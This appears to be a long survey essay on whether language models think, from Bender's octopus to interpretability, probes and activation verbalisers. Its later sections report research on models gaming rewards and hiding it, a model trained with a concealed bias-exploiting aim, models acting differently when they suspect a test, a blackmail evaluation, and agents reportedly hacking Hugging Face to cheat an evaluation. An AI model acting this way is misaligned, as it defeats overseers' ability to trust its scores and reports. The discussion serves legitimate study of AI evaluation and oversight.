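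In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for likeness. Their machine uses ten years of messages from one of the paper's authors to imitate that person in front of friends and colleagues. The interrogators chose the real author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend of the author competed against the machine as an impersonator, the interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. But even a machine that succeeded reliably would show that it could sound like one particular person, which takes no more intelligence than sounding like another.

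Jones and Bergen also conclude that the game tests likeness to humans, but they deny that a machine can win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real people it competes with. They are partly right, since keeping up a persona for 15 minutes, whatever the interrogator says, takes a flexible command of ordinary conversation. ELIZA could not follow a persona at all. Winning is good evidence of that command but poor evidence of how well a machine reasons, because few interrogators tested reasoning and a machine can lose by reasoning too well. If an interrogator asked a current model to prove a difficult theorem, for example, a correct proof would reveal that it was a machine.

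## Whether language models think: the arguments of 2020 to 2026

The imitation game has not settled whether language models think. Since 2020 the dispute has mostly been about the models' training, their mistakes, and what researchers find inside them.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" change if "baseball" came earlier. The model then gives every possible next token a probability. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" should be more probable than "aardvark". The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a body of human writing, often trillions of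 words long, while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token more probable. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this produces a system that continues texts plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. The most advanced models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer.

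### The octopus and the parrots

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), retell their main example. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns which words go with "tree" and can soon imitate either person. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus won't understand what a catapult is or be able to predict how it works.

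1. A model trained only on text encounters only the form of language.
2. Meaning depends on a connection between language and things outside it.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from form alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

This is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the view its best-known name when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that put words together by probability without reference to meaning. Their paper also covered bias and the environmental impact of training. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro considers the description reasonable for the models of that time but thinks the evidence now supports it less.

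Much of that evidence comes from looking inside models. In 2023 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves, and did so equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess what was on each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a game. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to change a square's contents. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

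The Othello model was in much the same position as the octopus, and it had built something that corresponded to a board it had never been shown. But Othello is a simple game with fixed rules, and later work suggests that the model relied on many local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than one consistent method. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is less clear-cut. Probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3, trained only on text, could match the names of bluish colours to numerical colour codes after being given examples for reddish ones.

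These results count against premise 3, the claim that form alone cannot reveal the connection to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein add that scientists infer what microscopic things are like from patterns in what they can observe, and that a clever enough octopus could similarly infer what sort of world would produce the messages. Structure alone may still leave a gap, because two different sets of things can have the same structure. The causes of the text could fill this gap. People write about cats because there are cats, so a long causal chain runs from cats to the model.

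Some philosophers argue that this chain is enough for a model's words to refer to things. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still talk about him, because the name has come down through a chain of speakers. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. Others reject premise 2, at least as a general rule. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist, so its meaning may come from its relations to other concepts, which can be learned from text.

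Premise 1 is no longer true of many models, since they also process images. Searle would answer that a camera only supplies more symbols. But the octopus argument fails to show what it was meant to show, that text could never be enough.

### "It only predicts the next word"

A different objection starts from how the models came about. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine several arguments of this kind, which they call debunking arguments. The most common is as follows.

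1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token in human writing.
2. This fully explains what the model writes.
3. If an explanation that doesn't mention thought fully accounts for some behaviour, the behaviour is no reason to believe in thought.
4. So what the model writes is no reason to believe that it thinks.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that step 3 holds only if the two explanations compete and the one that doesn't mention thought is better. They often don't compete, just as explaining someone's action by their neurons doesn't compete with explaining it by their reasons. Predicting a word doesn't exclude reasoning either, since being able to draw the conclusion helps in completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

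Explaining a model's output by its training also doesn't help us predict which problems the model will solve, because that explanation fits any output, including nonsense. If we suppose instead that a model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will solve new problems about false beliefs, and tests could show that we're wrong.

The debunking argument works much better against a model's reports of its own feelings than against its problem solving. Human writing is full of such reports, so a model would learn to produce them whether or not it felt anything. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives an example of how unreliable a model's descriptions of itself can be. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By contrast, a model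 can't reliably solve unfamiliar logic problems unless it has some way of working them out.

Other debunking arguments hold that a model's history is the wrong kind to produce understanding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may have to represent what people want in order to predict their writing or earn their approval, and that nobody has shown otherwise. Gilestro asks us to imagine finding the same model in an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. Many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. A model's history is still evidence about whether it understands, but it should count for less as we learn more about what the model does and how it does it.

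Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. The inference ignores later training, which has aims other than predicting tokens. It also confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make a comparison with evolution, which favours animals that survive and reproduce and has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds as a result.

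Critics of language models commit the redescription fallacy when they conclude that a model does not think because they see only arithmetic in it. Their reasoning resembles the common reading of Leibniz's mill, in which a visitor sees no thought among the parts and concludes that there is none.

Leibniz's argument was better than the objection that a language model "only predicts words", because he had a premise about what moving parts can never explain. People who raise the objection usually offer no such premise. The phrase also describes the task the model was built for, not what someone would see by walking around inside it, as Leibniz imagined.

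Researchers have since looked inside a small neural network that had learned to add as people do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. Later in training it learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, a general method that worked well on sums it had not seen. The researchers worked out from the parts how the network adds, as a visitor might inside an enlarged calculating machine. Leibniz could say that they had still not found a perception, which is a serious reply if the question is about conscious experience but not if it is about arithmetic.

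### Failures that no thinker would make

Descartes expected a machine's failures to reveal that it was not thinking, and critics of language models have collected many failures. In one psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could say what the person believed. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, the model often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar failure with an old riddle, in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man.

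The argument is that a model with a real ability would succeed on any task where that ability is enough. If it fails after a trivial change to the task, memorised patterns better explain its earlier successes. We reason the same way about a pupil who does well only on questions the teacher has used before.

This is a good form of argument, but it works only if nothing else explains the failure better. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. That is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors on Ullman's problems disappeared when researchers spelled out what the changes implied, for example that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The models had trouble with those implications rather than with the idea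 of a false belief.

People also make mistakes that look mindless, but nobody infers from them that people can't reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and language models have the same bias.

The examples also date quickly. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Success on the same puzzles is weak evidence too, because the puzzles and their answers are now all over the internet. Fresh variations are a better test. A long run of failures on them would show that a model lacked the ability in question, but not that it lacked all abilities. Keller and Eisenmann think many critics overlook this because they treat thinking as something a creature has either fully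 or not at all.

### The argument from rationality

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang gave a short argument that language models do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets it out as follows.

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

In this argument, being rational means making correct inferences in most cases. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. Stoljar and Zhang defend premise 2 by saying that a model's starting beliefs would only be about patterns of words. If it inferred a belief about a city from "'Paris' usually follows 'the capital of France is'", it would be confusing words with things. They support premise 1 by imagining someone whose beliefs never support one another.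 They say it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is one who is "in this egregious sense irrational".

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1. An irrational creature makes bad inferences, which are still inferences, and making inferences is a kind of thinking. So if language models were irrational, they would be thinking.

This reply works against anyone who says that thinkers must be rational by definition, but Stoljar and Zhang don't say that. They can answer that the teacher recognises the pupil's mistake as an inference because it resembles good reasoning. If none of a creature's beliefs were ever relevant to its other beliefs, there would be little reason to call any of its transitions between them inferences.

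Premise 2 is the weaker one. It assumes that a model has no beliefs except about words, which the octopus argument tried to prove. Evidence from models' internals counts against that assumption. Even a model that knew only about words might reason well from them, because what people write about Paris is evidence about Paris.

Gottlieb and colleagues think that models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association, as "Paris" may bring France to mind. Such thinking is neither rational nor irrational. To tell association from inference, they look at what can change a transition from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons don't break an association, but repeated experience of one thing without the other can (extinction), and so can attaching an opposite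 value to it (counterconditioning).

They then describe ways to change a language model. A model that has learned to write "furiously" after "sleep" will stop if it trains on enough text where "furiously" doesn't follow "sleep", which they count as extinction. If people give low scores to "that's a stupid question", further training makes the model stop saying it, which they count as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of words more random without acting on any particular transition from one word to the next.

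Conversation is the hard case for them, because a model can change its answer when a user gives it a reason. They reply that the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. On their view, any beliefs it has are stored in the parameters, so nothing the user says can become a belief or serve as the model's reason.

This reply fails because it counts only lasting beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves say at the start that thoughts include momentary judgements, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could have these in its activations, which change with every message. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may still follow an argument and find it persuasive, then forget it.

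There is also direct evidence that neural networks can do more than associate. Millière and Buckner describe a network that researchers trained on simple programs, in which one variable could take its value from a second, and the second from a third. The network learned a procedure for tracing a variable back to its value that worked for any variables and values. There is evidence that models trained on ordinary text have a general mechanism for syllogisms, which stored knowledge can override when the conclusion is hard to believe. This suggests that the models use a mixture of rules and associations, as people do.

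The steps a model writes before it answers are less reliable evidence. Some models have done better after training on written reasoning that was invalid or nonsensical, so the written steps may not be how the model reached its answer. Some philosophers also set a stricter standard for reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and it remains doubtful whether a model does that.

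### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Nearly every theory of these states requires internal representations and dispositions to act, so they examine each requirement in turn. They collect conditions for representation from several rival theories and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

| A representation must | Evidence from models |
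|---|---|
| Carry information about what it represents | A probe can read the Othello board from the activations |
| Affect what the system does | Changing those activations changes the moves |
| Take part in reasoning that makes sense | GPT-4 judged whether an improvised tool counts as a mop much as people did, giving more weight to its structure and use than to its maker's purpose |
| Have a structure that matches what it represents | GPT-3 could extend colour codes from reds to blues |
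| Result from a process of selection | Training keeps the parameters that reduce errors |

The evidence for the first two conditions is good, since anyone can repeat the experiments. It is weaker for the condition about reasoning. Some models that learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", and the Othello model's patchwork of rules doesn't look much like reasoning. The condition about selection is in doubt because, if training selects for predicting words, the states it produces may have only the function of tracking words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can predict a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Millière and Buckner report another answer, that later training rewards factual accuracy and so gives some states the function of tracking the world.

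On action, they consider two theories. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. The best evidence that language models meet this standard comes from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. An agent divides a job into parts, writes the code, tests it, and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the test failed and wants to meet the user's specification. Representationalists such as Fodor also require an internal state that represents the test as having failed and functions in the system as a belief should.

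Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action inconclusive. Users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. The first worry is not serious, since employees also take goals from other people, although they have desires of their own too. Instability is a bigger problem, because if a slight change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say what it wants.

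Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would explain why a model wants to win at chess in one conversation and to write poetry in another, but not why its aims would change within a single conversation. Alternatively, the model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. This could be true, but anyone who relies on this explanation needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise it could be made to fit any behaviour.

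Such evidence is hard to get. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used a small model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. But Millière and Buckner report that other truth probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. Those probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the training examples, rather than truth itself.

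Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to avoid the problem by starting from what models plainly seem to do. They argue that models answer questions, that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, and that models therefore have both. This argument is too quick, because we also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum. A critic can accept the everyday description and deny that it implies beliefs.

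### Whether readers supply the meaning

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls the meaning we find in a model's text "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this semantic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Putnam gave a good example, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him, and the likeness exists only for people who can recognise it.

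Unlike the ant, which couldn't add a hat to its picture if we asked, a language model can revise its text, explain it, and correct our misreadings of it. Readers therefore can't be supplying all of the meaning. It might still come from the people who wrote the training text, as the meaning of a library book comes from its author. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald develop this view but also raise a difficulty for it. A model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent names for its parts. No earlier writer used those names for those parts, so the model can't simply have inherited that use from its training text.

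Gilestro has a more general objection to Floridi, who argues that language models are not intelligent because intelligence requires dealing with meanings and the models deal only with the form of text. The conclusion follows from these premises, but Floridi never says what a model would have to do, or what researchers would have to find inside it, to show that it was dealing with meanings. Gilestro asks sceptics to name such a test in advance, and to choose one that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. If "real understanding" makes no detectable difference, we have no reason to believe that models lack it or that people have it.

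The demand for a detectable difference is reasonable, provided that the difference doesn't have to be in behaviour. Block's look-up table machine and Aunt Bertha give the same replies but produce them differently. The difference could even lie in the past. A perfectly forged banknote is worthless because of where it came from, which a detective might discover even though examining the note would not reveal it. A sceptic may say that understanding likewise depends on having learned words by living among people and things. That would meet the demand, but the sceptic would have to explain why history should matter to understanding as it does to money. Gilestro makes no claim about consciousness, where people disagree about what would count as a test.

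### Positions between yes and no

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. On this view, people's readiness to say that models know and want things is some evidence that models do, though science may overturn it. This evidence is stronger for states that require little, such as belief on a theory like Fodor's, than for consciousness. A model could have beliefs in this thin sense without the other things that go with belief in people, such as discomfort at being proved wrong. Critics may object that anything can have beliefs if we define belief loosely enough. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the thin definition picks out a real kind of mental state, which people also have. Whether it does depends on the theory of belief, and more experiments on language models won't settle the question alone.

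Shevlin, who also worked on that paper, compares three frameworks. On the first, models are mindless machines, and attributing mental states to them is both false and inappropriate. He thinks the usual arguments for this view confuse levels of explanation but are right about some mental states. Nausea, for example, seems to depend on particular bodily mechanisms, so a machine without them could not have it, whatever it said. Belief and desire depend much less on a system's internal workings.

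In the second framework, models play roles. We can say that a chatbot wants to help, just as we say that Hamlet wants revenge, and use this to predict what comes next without thinking that anyone has the desire. But this works for Hamlet because Shakespeare had a mind and could work out what such a prince would do. If a model only plays a character, something must work out what the character would say. If that is an actor inside the model, with beliefs and intentions of its own, then the actor is a homunculus and the same questions arise about it. If simpler processes work it out, the regress stops, but then it is no longer obvious why the character's beliefs must be pretence, since homuncular functionalists expect that simple processes produce people's beliefs too.

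Shevlin prefers the third framework, on which models may be minimal cognitive agents. On this framework, belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. A coding agent that has just seen a test fail may act on the belief that it failed as consistently as any programmer, and give up that belief as readily when the test passes, yet not remember any of this the next day.

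## Inner agents in the evaluation of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

People who evaluate AI systems often say that a model believes a test failed, that its planning module made a plan, or that one of its features detected deception. Each statement credits a system, or a part of it, with an ability that people have, though few evaluators imagine a little man in the software. In each case, we can ask whether anyone has explained the ability or only said where it is.

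Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even experts beg the question when they describe AI systems in mental terms. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" alone suggests a speaker. They recommend describing what a system has shown it can do, one capacity at a time. This is good advice, but evaluators can still use mental words such as "plans" or "detects" as long as they can replace them, when asked, with an explanation of how the system does it.

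### Planners and deception detectors

In many AI agents, the "planning module" is a language model instructed to list the steps of a job, and often the same model then carries them out. The planner therefore has all the system's abilities, so it isn't one of the simpler parts that homuncular functionalists ask for. An engineer fixing a bad plan needs to know which part wrote it, but knowing that doesn't explain how anything plans. The General Problem Solver offered a better explanation of planning, since none of its parts already had to know how to plan.

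The claim "This feature detects deception" is harder to judge. A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that researchers have picked out and named, often after looking at the texts that make it most active. The claim may mean only that the feature is active when a text is deceptive, which is a correlation. If it is meant to explain how the model recognises a lie, it is incomplete without an account of how the network gets from the words to the feature. Suppose the feature turns out to respond to phrases like "don't tell anyone". Responding to such phrases is a simple enough step, but it is a much smaller ability than detecting deception, since plenty of liars never use them.

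Labels have often been less accurate than they seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. In a more recent and encouraging result, which thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*, the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. thezvi thinks the work is important but that some people were too excited about it. Even if every neuron had one clear job, we could not learn from a list of the jobs how the neurons together produce an answer.

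### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic explained how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by tracing which of its features influenced which others.

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. One path combines the sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
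3. Another path combines the last digits. Features for a 6 and a 9 activate a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
4. Together the two paths favour 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The path for the last digits uses a memorised table, much like the one children learn for adding single digits. This table is tiny, unlike the one in Block's machine, and the model gets the answer only by combining the table's result with the estimate of size.

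None of these parts can add 36 and 59 by itself, so the explanation accounts for the ability using simpler ones. The computer running the model performs billions of additions for every word, but it would do the same if the model were writing about the weather, so those additions don't explain how the model gets 95.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also appeared in other contexts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore affects what the model writes in the way its label suggests.

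The study did not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it picks the numbers to add, and the researchers left both questions for later work. Dreyfus raised the same problem of relevance about programs, and Ryle raised it about the man rescuing a swimmer. Nothing suggests that an inner agent makes the choice, but nobody has yet described the simpler steps that make it.

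The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the schoolbook method, but the features that produced the 95 in this conversation were the same as before. The explanation probably didn't match the method because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, learned to do sums separately by getting better at predicting the answers, and was never trained to make the two agree.

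A model's account of itself is more output with its own causes, which may have little to do with the process the account describes. It is therefore not equivalent to the testimony of a witness who watched that process from inside. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Self-reports are sometimes accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which a researcher added a pattern for some concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes name the concept. So a report can depend on the state it describes. Evaluators have to check whether it does for each kind of report, because a model that can name an added concept may still be wrong about how it does arithmetic.

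### Whether the model uses a pattern

A probe may read information from patterns inside a network that the rest of the network doesn't use, just as a mechanic can judge an engine's speed by its noise, though the noise doesn't turn the wheels. To show that the model uses a pattern, researchers have to change it, as they did with the Othello board, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. They also have to leave everything else unchanged as far as they can.

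Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found patterns of internal activity that models use for a task and similar patterns that they don't. They took 150 short texts and placed each, with identical wording, in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message, or a system message, which is where developers put their instructions. In 13 of 25 models, internal activity distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. But only seven of the 13 could recognise the message as their own when asked who wrote it. An evaluator who looked only at the activations of the other six might have credited them with an ability they did not show.

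The researchers then edited six of the models that did recognise their messages. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, had answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for other people's. The edit gave the assistant's message the values that the same text had as a user's message, only along the few directions that distinguished the two. In all six models, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or below. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages more often, though in some cases only slightly.

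Two checks make this result convincing. Edits along random directions had much less effect, and the edited models still answered at least 93 per cent of unrelated questions correctly. Without these checks, an edit that stopped a model from talking about deception might only have damaged its ability to use language in general.

A failed edit proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A successful edit can also mislead. In Anthropic's circuit study, the researchers often had to make a feature far more active than normal to see an interesting effect, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

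*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal, and that is enough for a useful alarm. But a pattern can be present in a model without the model using it. To justify the word "know", the signal should also affect what the model does, such as whether it hides the cheating.

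Searle could still point out that the researchers chose the label "the assistant's own message," but the edit would have had the same effect on the model if they had called the pattern something else.

### One model that describes another

Finding and testing features one at a time is slow, so researchers have begun to train language models to describe the activations of other models in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their version a natural language autoencoder. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a few short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from those passages alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction matches the original. By the end of training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation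 in the activations.

The verbaliser can be rewarded for passages that are false or even unreadable. The researchers first train it on summaries that Claude wrote. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbaliser and reconstructor can therefore succeed by using words as a code. A good score shows that the passages contain information the reconstructor can use, but not that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean.

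The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims are usually right about the theme but wrong about the details. They also find that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, so they read the passages for repeated themes.

The verbaliser would be another homunculus if it were offered as a theory of how Claude understands text. It is itself a language model with all of Claude's abilities, and how it interprets activations is as mysterious as how Claude interprets words. But the verbaliser is not meant to be part of Claude, which works just as well without it. It translates Claude's activations into words without explaining how Claude thinks.

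Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser, which translates activations into words, could infer things that the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates the related question of whether such descriptions represent what the target model knows.

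The translator can be a different model from the one it describes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model with about 4 billion parameters decoded the activations of larger models better than translators matched to those models did. This makes it less plausible that the method works because a model is introspecting. It also means the translator can be less capable than the system it describes, although it still needs a good command of language.

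These tools are most useful when researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's passages suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

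The researchers used an edit to test another description. Claude had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude wrote the next one, the passages already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the passages and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with the new rhyme, though some of the lines were odd. This is good evidence that Claude had represented the end of the next line in advance and that the representation affected what it wrote. "Claude planned the rhyme" is therefore more than a figure of speech, although nobody has explained how Claude found a rhyme.

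Interpretability teams have become less focused on complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described how their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text need evaluating before anyone relies on them, because they sometimes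 invent details.

### Whether there is someone behind the assistant

When a chatbot writes "I", it isn't obvious what the word refers to. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that the assistant is a character the network plays. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the new reply may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The network had not selected an object when the character claimed to have one in mind. Anthropic has since given a similar account, in which a network first learns from human writing to produce many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

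The results from Li and colleagues fit this view. Models claimed any text that the researchers wrote and put in the assistant's place in the conversation. The models were recognising the assistant's role, and editing the pattern that marked this role could also change how they behaved. In one game, a message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The edits could change whether a model acted as the player who had chosen the number or the one who had to guess it, even though nobody had asked the model who wrote the message.

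If the assistant is a character, it need not have an actor behind it, because simpler processes could produce its lines, just as they produce the answer to 36 + 59 without any part that adds the two numbers. There is also no untouched original agent underneath. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that training a model to be an assistant changes the same parameters that hold its knowledge and skills, rather than attaching a removable filter to a neutral core.

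A further agent would be worth believing in if researchers found an aim that stayed the same when the character changed and explained choices that neither the character nor its instructions could explain. Researchers deliberately built the closest case so far. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the software that scores models during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

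Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with this model. With a verbaliser, the agent could do so even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, it noticed the chocolate in a recipe and then found passages that described the behaviour as exploiting a known bias. These passages appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

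This shows that a model can have a hidden aim and that investigators can sometimes find it, but not that there was an agent behind the assistant. An assistant that had the hidden aim itself would explain the evidence just as well. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by having the same network write as a pirate or a Victorian doctor and checking whether the chocolate still appeared.

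A system can pursue a goal that no single part of it has, so evaluators should not be reassured if they find no central agent. A coding agent, for example, works in a loop in which software carries out what the model writes, such as an instruction to run a test, and adds the result to the model's next input. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that such a loop can act as a decision-making controller, although each step is still a prediction of the next token. Denying that the agent has a goal because none of its parts has one would be the mereological fallacy in reverse.

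The parts of a system can also be whole agents. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation. The group's actions were directed at a goal, and posed the same problem for Hugging Face, whether or not one agent was in charge.

### Remembered answers and suspected tests

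If a system's goals and abilities belong to the whole system, the obvious way to investigate them is to observe its behavior, although a good result may come from memory. A language model isn't a look-up table, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* accepts that models repeat some of their training text word for word. It recommends checking whether a particular output is close to something in that text, instead of assuming that all output is copied or that none is.

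Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can recognise a published test. While Claude Opus 4.6 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the verbaliser's passages sometimes mentioned the benchmark by name. This suggests that the model had met the benchmark, or writing about it, during training. The model may not have seen the solutions, but its correct solutions are still weaker evidence of programming skill. To avoid the same problem in their own experiment, the researchers chose an agent that did not know the published paper about the chocolate-loving model it was investigating. An agent that knew the paper could have given the answer without investigating.

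A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by sampling 50 random tokens from each response and checking whether any of the verbaliser's passages mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never stated this suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the measure flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

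Nobody can directly observe what the model suspects, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal pattern for being tested and fell when they weakened it. They also rewrote test questions to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On all 11 evaluations they rewrote, the measure fell or stayed the same. But the measure doesn't show how strongly a model suspects a test. On one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because 50 tokens were too few to capture the relevant sentence in a very long response.

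It is hard to predict how a model's suspicion that it is being tested will affect its behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, edited models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed the suspicion of a test, and fewer when they added it. A model that behaves well in tests might therefore behave worse elsewhere.

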